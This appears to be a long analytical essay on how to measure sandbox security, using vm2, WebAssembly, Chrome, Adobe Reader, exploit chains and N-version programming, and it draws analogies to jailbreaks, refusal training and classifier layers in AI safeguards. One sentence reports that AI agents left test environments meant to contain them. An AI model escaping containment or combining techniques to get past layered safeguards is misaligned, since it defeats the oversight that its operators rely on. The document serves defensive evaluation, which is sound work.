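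The total also depends on how hard people looked, and the list is incomplete. It has only four entries for 2023, fewer than Vonblankenburg counted in four months of that year. The total therefore doesn't show that vm2 became ten times worse, but there is no sign that the holes are running out. In late September, the threat-intelligence service OffSeq (2026) rated another flaw critical.

Several of the 2026 entries apply only to recent versions of Node.js. An application's owner can therefore make the sandbox vulnerable by updating Node.js, even if vm2's code hasn't changed.

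By March 2026, vm2's maintainers warned on its front page that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and that nobody should rely on the library alone. People still use and repair vm2, but its maintainers no longer present it as enough to contain untrusted code.

### Too many routes to the same power

Java, Python and JavaScript each offer many ways to do the same thing. A program can open a file directly, but it may also be able to reach it through an error message, a debugging tool or a trusted library that opens files for its own purposes. Whoever writes the guard has to foresee all of these routes, including combinations of features that are harmless separately, while an attacker needs only one. A repair usually closes only the route that somebody reported, and the next version of the language may add new ones.

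Guarding a program from outside its process is easier. Whatever language features the program uses, it normally has to ask the operating system to open a file, and an outer guard can check the request there. Browsers confine web pages partly this way. An outer guard is also somewhat protected, because a bug that lets hostile code rewrite any object in its own process still doesn't give that code access to the guard's memory.

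These three histories cannot show whether the shared process or the enormous number of routes matters more, because all three sandboxes had both problems. Designs with only one of these problems help separate their effects.

### In-process sandboxes with a small interface

Programmers can translate programs from other languages into WebAssembly, a compact low-level code that browsers and servers often run in the same process as other code. A WebAssembly module starts with access to little more than its own block of memory, and the surrounding program must supply every outside function it may call. The guard's author therefore works from a short list of what is allowed, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. WebAssembly also has a formal specification that defines exactly what each instruction may do.

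Engines that run WebAssembly still have serious bugs. In *Wasmtime Patches Two Critical Sandbox Escapes*, Delgado (2026) reported in October that the developers of Wasmtime, one such engine, had fixed two escapes rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Both bugs were in the compiler, which turns modules into machine code, and one affected only ARM64 processors (The Hacker News, *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes*, 2026). A formal specification gives no protection where the compiler departs from it, but developers can correct the compiler to match it, whereas Stinner had to keep deciding which parts of Python to forbid next.

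V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, has an internal sandbox meant to confine memory corruption to a reserved region. Its designers assumed that attackers would keep finding ways to corrupt the engine's memory. Confining the damage is a much narrower task than judging what a JavaScript program is trying to do. Researchers have found ways to bypass this sandbox too, and Chrome keeps a separate operating-system sandbox around the whole process.

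PyPy, an alternative version of Python, offers a sandbox that combines a rich language with an outside guard. Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, explained that by default all of the sandboxed code's access to the system goes through an application in a separate process. Stinner (2012), in *Sandboxing Python*, quoted a colleague who argued that this design leaves very little code to review, and agreed that it looked better. But he had also heard that somebody then has to write the policy for what to allow, which is very hard.

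isolated-vm, which Simek recommended in 2023 as a replacement for vm2, is a less encouraging example. It gives untrusted code its own instance of V8, which separates the code more cleanly than vm2's stand-in objects did, but that instance runs in the same process as the host program. The library's author says it needs major changes for stability and security, including a multi-process design, and has no current plan to make them.

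Sharing a process therefore does not by itself make a sandbox unsafe. The case that WebAssembly is harder to escape than vm2 is fairly strong, and it rests mainly on WebAssembly's design, which leaves far fewer routes to guard. A raw count of flaws would be less reliable evidence because it also reflects how many people use and test each product.

### The prediction for AI safeguards

A guard is likely to do worst when it shares the machinery of what it guards and also has to handle an open-ended language, as refusal training seems to do. Such a guard will probably fail often, perhaps after a quiet period when few capable people were trying to break it. Repairs will probably stop the reported trick but miss close variants, and gradually block more and more harmless uses. A new version of the core may reopen old holes or create new ones, even if the developers don't change the safeguard's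 rules.

The prediction would be wrong if skilled testers kept looking but found fewer and fewer ways past the guard, without the guard becoming a nuisance to everyone else. It would also be in doubt if one repair regularly stopped a whole family of bypasses, including ones nobody had reported.

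## Counting escapes from operating-system and virtual-machine sandboxes

Google's Chrome browser has confined web pages in separate processes since 2008, when it launched with the sandbox switched on, according to Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008). Attackers have had 18 years to work on the sandbox, and they do get past it. Google keeps repairing it and has kept the design, whereas the maintainers of Java and pysandbox gave up theirs.

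It is hard to establish how often attackers succeed, because most published statistics count flaws rather than break-ins. Some of the best-known totals include flaws that are not enough to escape a sandbox.

### A guard in another process

A browser has to interpret whatever a website sends it, including page layouts, images and JavaScript programs. The code for this is complicated, and a mistake in it can let a hostile page take over the process running it. Chrome therefore does most of this work in processes called renderers, which have almost no rights of their own. A more privileged process, the broker, performs tasks such as opening files for the renderers if its rules allow.

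When someone attaches a photo to a message on a webmail page, the renderer that displays the page cannot open the photo itself. It has to go through the broker, which keeps a list of the files each renderer may upload. Barth, Jackson and Reis also explain in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* how the broker avoids handling dangerous content. To show a website's icon, it downloads the image but leaves the decoding to a renderer, which returns a plain bitmap. An attacker who knows a flaw in the image decoder can use it to take over only a renderer.

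Chromium's *Sandbox*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, tells developers to assume that sandboxed code is malicious. On Windows, the renderer also checks the rules before it contacts the broker, but only to save time. Security depends on the broker's check, which a hijacked renderer cannot change. pysandbox had only checks that ran inside the sandboxed process.

The broker's rules are simple. One might let a renderer read any file in a certain folder whose name matches a pattern.

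The guard includes Windows as well as the broker. Code in a renderer can call Windows directly, and the sandbox relies on Windows to refuse because the process lacks the necessary rights. According to Chromium's document, a bug in Windows could let malware bypass both these restrictions and the broker's rules. An assessor who applies Anderson's third requirement, that the guard be small enough to verify, would therefore have to include much of Windows.

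Barth and colleagues, then employed by Google, estimated how much the design would help by taking a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari and working out where each would have been in Chrome. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox could limit the damage. Another 11 would have been in the privileged part of the browser. The estimate assumes that attackers can't escape the sandbox.

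The count also depends on what the sandbox is supposed to protect. The browser sandbox was originally meant to stop attackers from installing malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files. An attacker who hijacked the renderer could still read the cookies for every website and all the passwords saved in the browser without escaping the sandbox.

### The record by product

| Sandbox | Period | Public record |
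|---|---|---|
| Adobe Reader | November 2010 to February 2013 | No confirmed escape in real attacks for 27 months, then one |
| Chrome | 2025 | Six, seven or eight exploited flaws, of which at least three helped attackers leave the sandbox |
| Chrome | 2026, to 10 November | Eight exploited flaws, of which one probably helped attackers leave |
| All browsers | 2025 | Five flaws that attackers used to escape, two of them outside the browser's own code |
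| Phone operating systems | 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 17, 9 and 15 exploited flaws, not all of them escapes |
| Virtual machines | November 2026 | Fixes for two named escape flaws in ChromeOS, with no mention of attacks |
| Containers | 2025 | No separate figure in Google's yearly review |

Nobody should rank these products by the numbers in the last column, because the rows count different things.

### Adobe Reader's 27 months

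Adobe Reader, a free PDF viewer, needed a sandbox because attackers often targeted it. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that the antivirus company F-Secure considered it the most exploited Windows application. McAfee, another antivirus company, found that about 28% of known software exploits in early 2010 targeted it. Adobe consulted experts from Google and Microsoft and built a sandbox with a broker process. Adobe released it that November, and Microsoft welcomed it in *Adobe Reader X* (2010). Adobe had said the first version would restrict writing to the computer but not reading from it, so an attacker could read the user's files without escaping the sandbox.

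The first confirmed escape came in February 2013, when Adobe patched two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. According to Threatpost, the victims received a PDF disguised as a visa application form, and the attack worked even on a fully patched Windows 7 computer.

Those 27 months are better evidence than vm2's eight years without an advisory, because criminals were attacking Reader heavily before Adobe added the sandbox. But Adobe still supported version 9, which had no sandbox, so attackers had easier targets.

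Somebody may have escaped Adobe Reader's sandbox earlier. Krebs on Security's *Experts Warn of Zero-Day Exploit for Adobe Reader* reported in November 2012 that, according to the Moscow forensics firm Group-IB, criminals were selling an exploit that worked on the sandboxed versions. Softpedia's *Adobe Fixes Reader Flaw, but It's Uncertain If It's the Zero-Day Found* later reported that Group-IB had still not given Adobe the promised details, so the claim remained unconfirmed. If the claim was true, the sandbox lasted at most 24 months before someone escaped it.

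### Six, seven or eight Chrome flaws in 2025

Even for a single year, the number of Chrome zero-days depends on who counts them. For 2025, Kovacs (2026), in *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026*, found six in Google's tracker and seven in the catalogue of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. ThaiCERT's article of the same title (2026) gives eight.

The difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion. CISA's catalogue covers exploited flaws whether or not the attacks began before the fix. *Hackers Are Actively Exploiting a New Chrome Zero-Day* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, also gives eight, but describes some of them as demonstrated in proof-of-concept attacks rather than exploited. That would account for the higher total, though a single blog post is weak evidence.

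As a rough check, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the yearly review by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, counted 100 exploited zero-days across all software in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historic low. That means at most eight browser flaws, so if Chrome had eight, Safari and Firefox had none. Six Chrome flaws seems more plausible under the review's definition, which requires malicious use before a public patch.

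These totals don't count escapes. A 2025 review by Charrier and colleagues described five flaws that attackers used to escape a browser's sandbox, all of which depended on a particular operating system or on particular hardware, such as a graphics chip. Earlier escapes, including one from 2021 and two from 2023, had used flaws in the general sandbox machinery. The five newer flaws show that the Chromium document's warning about the operating system was well founded.

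Three of the five involved mistakes in Chrome's own code for handling those components, so they would normally appear in Chrome's total. The other two were in Android and in a graphics library from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A list of Chrome flaws would omit those two, even though attackers used them to escape Chrome's sandbox. The list would include another 2025 flaw that attackers combined with one of the escapes, although that flaw only gave them control of a renderer.

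### Chrome in 2026

Markovic (2026), in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*, listed seven exploited Chrome flaws up to early September. Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, reported an eighth in November. These flaws can be roughly sorted using their published descriptions.

| Month | Component | What the flaw gave an attacker |
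|---|---|---|
| February | CSS, which controls the look of pages | Code inside the sandbox |
| March | Skia, a graphics library | Unclear |
| March | V8, the JavaScript engine | Probably code inside the sandbox |
| April | Dawn, a graphics layer | A further step after taking over a renderer |
| June | V8 | Code inside the sandbox |
| September | V8 | Code inside the sandbox |
| September | V8 | Code inside the sandbox |
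| November | XML, a data format | Probably code inside the sandbox |

SC Media's *Google releases emergency update for fifth Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild* (2026) gives the components of the first four flaws. The two "probably" entries are inferences from Chrome's original design, which put both JavaScript and XML parsing in the renderer. For the first September flaw, BugsToday's *Chrome Just Patched Another Zero-Day. Attackers Were Already Using It* (2026) describes code running inside the sandbox.

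The April flaw is the best candidate for an escape. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) describes an attacker who has already compromised the renderer. SecurityWeek (2026) noted that attackers often use this type of flaw to escape a sandbox or run code, but Google gave no details of the attacks.

At least four flaws therefore gave attackers control of a renderer, while only one appears to have let them escape it. Some attackers may have used undetected escapes, or flaws in Windows or Android that appear on other lists. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (2026), attackers probably combined the June flaw with an escape. Others may not have needed to escape, because code inside the sandbox can still be useful for stealing data from the browser and hijacking the user's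 sessions, as Kovacs pointed out about the February flaw.

Exploited flaws are a tiny share of those Google fixes. Markovic counted 230 fixes in the update for the second September flaw, and *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026) reported another 229 on 2 December. Raw counts are a poor way to compare Chrome's security with that of vm2, which had 45 entries for the year, because Chrome is a far larger program and far more people search it for flaws.

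### Phones, containers and virtual machines

Phones run each app in a sandbox, and attackers who want to spy on the owner usually have to break out of the first app they compromise. Charrier and colleagues counted 17 exploited zero-days in phone operating systems in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

The latest rise, from 9 flaws to 15, doesn't necessarily mean many more attacks. Several of the methods that researchers uncovered in 2025 used three or more flaws each, and researchers recovered more of these methods in full, where before they had sometimes found only one flaw. Two more three-flaw methods would be enough to produce the rise.

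A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system inside. The program that runs it, called a hypervisor, controls its access to the real hardware. A container is lighter. It keeps programs separate but shares the host's kernel, the central part of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel can be enough to let an attacker out of a container, whereas an attacker who controls the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. This is a reason to expect containers to fail more often.

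The public figures are too sparse to test this. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, 2026) lists fixes for two named flaws that allow escapes from virtual machines, one of high severity and one of medium, but doesn't mention attacks. Charrier and colleagues report continued exploitation of products from VMware, a major maker of virtual-machine software, but don't count how many attackers got out of a virtual machine and give no figure for containers. In 2026, AI agents also left test environments meant to contain them, and a count of exploited zero-days might not include such cases.

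### What a falling count can mean

All these figures cover only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. If attackers used 20 browser exploits in one year and defenders caught half of them, the count would be 10. If attackers used 40 the next year but hid them better, and defenders caught only a fifth, the count would fall to 8 although the number of exploits had doubled. Charrier and colleagues think the low share for browsers suggests both that better defences are working and that attackers have become harder to observe.

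Attackers can also move to other targets. Between 2024 and 2025, exploited zero-days in business software and equipment rose from 36 to 43, and those in operating systems from 31 to 39. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to keep broadening their targets as browsers and phones become harder to exploit. A more secure browser would be a success for its developers, but it wouldn't help a company whose intruders switch to its network equipment.

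The fall may not have continued. Chrome had eight exploited flaws by 10 November 2026, matching the highest of the three totals for all of 2025.

The number of users also matters. Lilly (2026), in *Billions Of Chrome Users Urged To Update Now Over $1K 0-Day Flaw*, put the number of desktop users at risk from one flaw in the billions. Attackers can use one flaw against a single person or a million, so a count of eight exploited flaws a year, which sounds low for a program with so many users, does not show how many people were attacked.

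Many attackers with such exploits probably choose their victims carefully. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reported that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Commercial spyware companies, most of which sell mainly to governments, accounted for 18, and state espionage groups for 15. A journalist whom a government wants to watch therefore faces a much higher risk when using Chrome than an ordinary user, who may never meet an attacker able to escape its sandbox.

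### Prices as a second measure

An assessor can learn something about attack effort from prices even when nobody catches the attacker. If a competent seller regularly offers working escapes for $50,000, an escape probably doesn't cost much more than that to develop. The Reader exploit of 2012 had an asking price of $30,000 to $50,000, but this is weak evidence because nobody has shown that the exploit worked or that a buyer paid that price.

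Bounties, the rewards that companies pay researchers for reporting flaws, are easier to verify but harder to interpret. Google paid $55,000 for the V8 flaw it fixed in June, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* (2026), and $2,500 for the second V8 flaw of September. The bounty for the first September flaw was about $1,000, according to Lilly's headline. Attackers exploited all three flaws, each of which let them run code inside the sandbox. A 55-fold difference between such similar flaws can hardly reflect the effort an attacker needed. A bounty pays for a report, which may not include a working exploit, so it is a poor estimate of the effort an escape takes.

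Hacking contests such as Pwn2Own come closer to a test. Researchers win cash for breaking into current software in front of judges, so a win proves that the exploit works. But contestants prepare beforehand, so the time on stage measures only how long it takes to use a finished technique, like the 25 minutes Hobbs spent on the vault door. When no one attempts a target, the reason may be that it is very strong or that the prize is too small.

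### Separating the two kinds of jailbreak

Chrome's figures suggest counting two kinds of jailbreak separately. If a prompt gets past refusal training but a classifier blocks the answer, this is roughly like running code inside the sandbox. It is like a sandbox escape only if the harmful answer reaches the attacker. A company that adds the two together gets a total as ambiguous as Chrome's, which could be six, seven or eight.

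If classifiers work like a browser's sandbox, failures of refusal training should be common and fairly harmless. Users should rarely get harmful answers, and those who do should mostly be skilled or well funded. The comparison would be doubtful if harmful answers reached users nearly as often as refusal training failed, or if amateurs could get them in an afternoon.

Detection bias also affects counts of jailbreaks. A browser escape often leaves malware on the victim's computer, where an investigator may find it, but a successful jailbreak may leave only a conversation in the company's log, which the classifier has already mislabelled as harmless. If the company has kept the log, it can search it again with a better classifier.

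## Counting the flaws an attacker must combine

An attacker usually needs an exploit chain of at least two flaws to escape a browser's sandbox. The length of the chain can be counted even when nobody knows how many attacks took place, but it is only a rough measure of how well layers of defence work. Two chains of three flaws can take very different amounts of work, and extra layers add much less protection if they tend to fail together.

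### From one flaw to several

In March 2012, Google held Pwnium, a contest with cash prizes for breaking into Chrome, and received two winning entries. One entrant, who called himself Pinkie Pie, needed six flaws to run his own code outside the sandbox. According to Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012), he used them to move through several processes with different privileges.

The same post estimated that the other entry, by Sergey Glazunov, used roughly 10 bugs. Three weeks later, Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) counted 14 "bugs, quirks and missed hardening opportunities" in it, and noted in a footnote that it was easy to lose count. The total depends on whether harmless oddities and missing precautions are counted along with outright mistakes. Matching bug numbers in the two posts show that both entrants used one of the same flaws.

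Google blocked both entries within 24 hours. A long chain of flaws helps the defenders here because they can break it by fixing any one of them. But the attacker can keep the other flaws and look for a replacement.

Pinkie Pie won the $60,000 prize again that October with a shorter chain of only two flaws, even though Google had repaired the earlier flaws and added further protections. Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012) places one of the two in the renderer and the other in the layer that carries messages between Chrome's processes.

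Pwn2Own, a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, covers more products. After ten years of the contest, Gorenc (2017) wrote in *Pwn2Own 2017* that for browsers "a single bug no longer cuts it". Contestants also had to escape a sandbox and sometimes gain higher privileges on the computer. The organisers bought 51 flaws that year and saw 19 successful demonstrations, or roughly 2.7 flaws per demonstration, though the targets included office software and operating systems as well as browsers.

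| Date | What the attacker broke | Flaws | Where they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Chrome (Pinkie Pie) | 6 | Several Chrome processes |
| March 2012 | Chrome (Glazunov) | 10 to 14 | Mostly Chrome |
| October 2012 | Chrome | 2 | Renderer, message layer |
| March 2017 | Edge, then Windows | 3 | Two in Edge, one in the Windows kernel |
| March 2017 | Edge, then the virtual machine around it | 3 | Edge, Windows kernel, VMware Workstation |
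| May 2025 | VMware ESXi | 1 | Hypervisor |
| May 2026 | Edge's sandbox | 4 | Not stated |
| May 2026 | VMware ESXi, including another customer's machine | 1 | Hypervisor |
| October 2026 | Chrome, then Windows | 3 | Not stated |

*The Results* (Childs, 2017) describes the two entries from 2017. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports the 2025 results, and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports the 2026 Edge result. Childs reported the second ESXi result two days after the Edge one. The last row shows a chain built by the security company XBOW.

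The number of flaws an attacker needs to break a browser rose from one to several, but the table shows no steady growth after that. The 2026 chains are about as long as those from 2017 and much shorter than Glazunov's. Contest entries are a small sample, and an unusual one because contestants choose their own targets and stop looking once they have a working chain.

Attacks on phones in 2025 were similarly mixed. Some attackers chained three or more flaws, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to better protection of the most sensitive parts of a phone. Others used only one flaw because they settled for less, such as access to one app's data.

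### Why a chain of one can be harder than a chain of four

The 2026 Edge entry earned $175,000 for four flaws, and the ESXi entry earned $200,000 for one. ESXi is a hypervisor that companies use to run many virtual machines on one server, so an escape can expose all of them. Nobody had broken it at Pwn2Own before 2025, and in 2026 another contestant failed to break it in the time allowed. The organisers set prizes partly by how important a target is, so the amounts don't measure difficulty directly. Still, a single flaw in ESXi is probably harder to find than some of the flaws in longer chains.

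The number of flaws also depends on where the attacker starts. The 2017 team that broke out of a virtual machine began with a web page in Edge and had to get through the browser and Windows before attacking the hypervisor. The ESXi contestants started inside the virtual machine, so the hypervisor was the only barrier left.

The number of flaws also doesn't show how long the work takes. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reported that XBOW needed six days for its chain of three flaws, all of which Google has since repaired. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that an Anthropic model had assembled a chain of four flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) covered five working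 chains from laboratory tests of a later Anthropic model. If models make each flaw easier to find, a chain of the same length gives the defender less time.

### Site Isolation

Chrome's original sandbox left data inside the browser exposed to anyone who hijacked a renderer, partly because pages from different websites could share the same renderer. Site Isolation, which Google turned on for desktop users in 2018, gives each site's pages their own renderer. The privileged browser process then blocks each renderer from getting most sensitive data from other sites. An attacker who hijacks a renderer therefore usually needs another flaw to read, for example, the user's webmail.

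Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, found 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018 that would have let a page read another site's contents. The new design mitigates these flaws, with some exceptions. Researchers reported nine such flaws in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after. These numbers are small, and some researchers may have lost interest in flaws that had become less useful. Reis and colleagues, who worked for Google, expected attention to move to other weaknesses. They had already received reports of ways to make two sites share a process, and of 14 flaws that exposed images or media, which Site Isolation does not protect.

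Building the layer took almost 450,000 lines of code. It increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% but slowed page loads by at most 2.25%. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome on Android began by isolating only sites that users log into. The same attack could therefore need two flaws on a laptop but only one on a phone.

Site Isolation also helped against an attack its designers had not planned for. In 2018, researchers published Spectre, a processor weakness that can let a program read memory elsewhere in its own process, even if the browser has no bugs. Browser makers tried making clocks less precise and changing how they compiled JavaScript, but the attack had too many variants to block one by one, and the compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15%. Site Isolation instead moves the valuable data out of the process, so it can work without recognising the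 attack. It does not stop variants that read across processes, which Reis and colleagues left to the makers of operating systems and hardware.

Site Isolation adds little difficulty for an attacker who wants to install malware. He still has to get from a renderer to the rest of the computer, as he did before 2018. When a product has an extra layer of protection, an assessor should therefore ask which attacks have to pass through it.

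### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a system has three layers, and tests show that each lets through 5% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Independence means that passing the first layer tells us nothing about whether an attack will pass the second. Without that assumption, the second and third factors have to be the chances for attacks that have already passed the earlier layers. If such an attack passes each remaining layer half the time, the result is

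0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1 in 80.

This is a hundred times worse, although each layer on its own may still let through exactly 5% of all attacks.

| Chance of passing each later layer, for attacks that passed the ones before | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent layers) | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 320 |
| 50% | 1 in 80 |
| 100% (all three miss the same attacks) | 1 in 20 |

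Testing the whole system, unlike testing each layer separately, can show which row applies, and it need not take thousands of attempts. Out of 400 varied attacks, about five should succeed if the true rate is 1 in 80, and most likely none will if it is 1 in 8,000.

Even the top row can overstate the protection. It applies to an attacker who makes one attempt at the whole system and learns only whether it worked. Software researchers can usually run a copy of the program on their own computers and study one layer at a time. For an attacker who can tell when he has passed a layer, each extra layer adds to the work instead of multiplying it. If an attempt on a layer succeeds one time in 20, he needs about 20 attempts per layer, or 60 for all three, compared with about 8,000 if he had to pass all three at once.

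### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers hoped for independent failures long before language models had classifiers around them. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and the computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should rarely be wrong.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before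 Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst passed 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 tests with joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

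Using programmers from separate universities did not prevent shared faults. Every one found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers made the same mistaken assumption about comparing angles, and more than one overlooked the same special case in deciding whether three points lie on a line. That oversight made one program fail 231 of the million tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

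Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students, that the task was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that nobody had imposed a strict development method. Avizienis argued that the programmers would have removed most of the faults if they had used such a method.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own studies for which failure rates had been published. The students had also tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written faults that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

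The best answer to the critics came from a repeat of the experiment by a group that was led by David Eckhardt of NASA and included one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* studied 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The objection about size is harder to dismiss, since none of these experiments used a large program. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still called the matter debatable.

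In the experiment, voting among versions reduced failures, but by far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on about 7 tests in 10,000, and a majority vote among three failed on about 4 in 100,000. With independent failures, the vote would have failed on roughly 1 in a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models write code so cheaply. If the same model writes every version, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes.

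### What keeps layers apart, and what joins them

Sandbox layers should be less prone to failing together than Knight and Leveson's programs, which all performed the same task. A browser and a hypervisor perform different tasks, so a case that is difficult for one may not arise in the other. The tenfold excess of joint failures among those programs is therefore a reason to doubt that sandbox layers fail independently, but not an estimate of how often they fail together.

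The 2017 escape from Edge through the virtual machine is a good example of fairly separate layers. The attackers needed a flaw in the browser, one in the Windows kernel and one in VMware's software. Different teams at two companies had written the code, and each flaw was a different kind of memory error. Each layer ran with different privileges, so control of the browser did not give the attackers control of the hypervisor.

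Many defences stop only one kind of flaw, so it matters whether the flaws an attacker must combine differ in kind. Glazunov's chain against Chrome involved no memory corruption, so protections against memory corruption could not stop it. Memory errors did, however, account for roughly 35% of the exploited zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025. Two layers written in languages that allow such errors may have similar weaknesses even if different teams wrote them independently.

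Layers can also share a supplier. One attack on Android phones combined three flaws, one in Chrome's renderer and two in Qualcomm graphics software (a library and a driver).

A shared kernel is a more serious problem. Site Isolation and Chrome's sandbox both depend on the operating system to keep processes apart. Reis and colleagues say they trust this boundary and leave attacks on the kernel out of scope. A suitable kernel flaw could therefore defeat both layers at once, just as it could let an attacker out of a container.

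Sometimes one flaw lets an attacker skip a layer. In 2025, attackers used an Android flaw to go directly from a hijacked Chrome renderer to a service with system-level privileges, without needing a separate flaw in Chrome's broker. An assessor who multiplied the broker's failure rate into the total would have underestimated the risk of this attack.

### What separate AI layers would look like

If an AI company's safeguards are as separate as the layers in the 2017 escape, a user who has got past refusal training should usually need a different technique to get past the classifier. A single prompt that regularly defeats both would count against the comparison, just as a kernel flaw that opens two sandboxes would.

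Failure rates for each layer aren't enough to show whether an attacker must combine several flaws. A company should also report how many of the attacks that pass the first layer pass the second, and its testers should include people who know about both layers and are trying to get past them together.

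## Measuring how fast holes are closed and whether they run out

Google blocked both winning entries at its 2012 hacking contest within 24 hours. Few repairs reach users that fast, and writing the repair is often the shortest part of the wait. An assessor also needs to know whether repairs are reducing the number of flaws left, because a company can fix every reported flaw within a week and still have as many at the end of the year as at the start.

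### From report to restart

When someone reports a flaw, the developers confirm it, decide how serious it is, and write and test a repair. In an open-source project such as Chromium, the repair then goes into the public code, where anyone can read it before users receive it. During this delay, called the patch gap, the repair itself adds to the danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack people who still run the old version.

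Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, split the delay into its parts for three browser projects, using averages for 75 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021.

| Browser project | Flaws | Days from report to public repair | Days from public repair to release (patch gap) | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
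| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit (Safari) | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

More than 80% of Chrome's delay came after the repair was public. Firefox's developers look slower in the third column partly because they hold security repairs back from the public code, which gives attackers less time to study them. A company that advertises how quickly it writes repairs may therefore be quoting a less important number than the delay after a repair becomes public.

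The table stops at release, but users still have to install the update. Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only when the browser restarts. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team says triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days, and warns that waiting for users to restart can add significantly to the risk. A patch gap measured only to release therefore understates how long users are exposed.

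### Chrome's faster schedule

Google has shortened the gap mainly by releasing updates more often.

| Start | New version | Security updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Every 6 weeks | Every 2 weeks |
| 2021 (Chrome 94) | Every 4 weeks | Every 2 weeks |
| August 2023 (Chrome 116) | Every 4 weeks | Weekly |
| September 2026 (Chrome 153) | Every 2 weeks | Weekly, with a pilot of two a week |

In *Speeding up Chrome's release cycle*, Mineer (2021) announced the end of the six-week cycle, which had lasted for more than a decade. According to Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023), the average patch gap fell from 35 days to around 15 after Chrome began releasing security updates every two weeks. Schoen's 24.6 days lies between the two, probably because his sample includes flaws from before and after the change.

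Google expected weekly updates to save another 3.5 days on average, which matches a simple calculation. A repair that is ready at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between updates, which is 7 days with an update every two weeks and 3.5 days with one every week. Two updates a week would cut the wait to 1.75 days. Each halving of the interval saves half as much time as the one before, and more frequent updates don't make users restart any sooner.

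The stated reasons for the faster schedule changed during 2026. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026), which announced the latest change in March, was mostly about delivering features and improvements sooner. By the launch on 8 September, *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) also cited the larger number of patches that resulted from AI discovery tools and outside reports. Google was still piloting the twice-weekly security updates when TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported on them in August, and it had not said whether it would keep them.

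Google is also trying to shorten the wait for a restart. It is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. On Macs, Chrome 150 and later restart themselves if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

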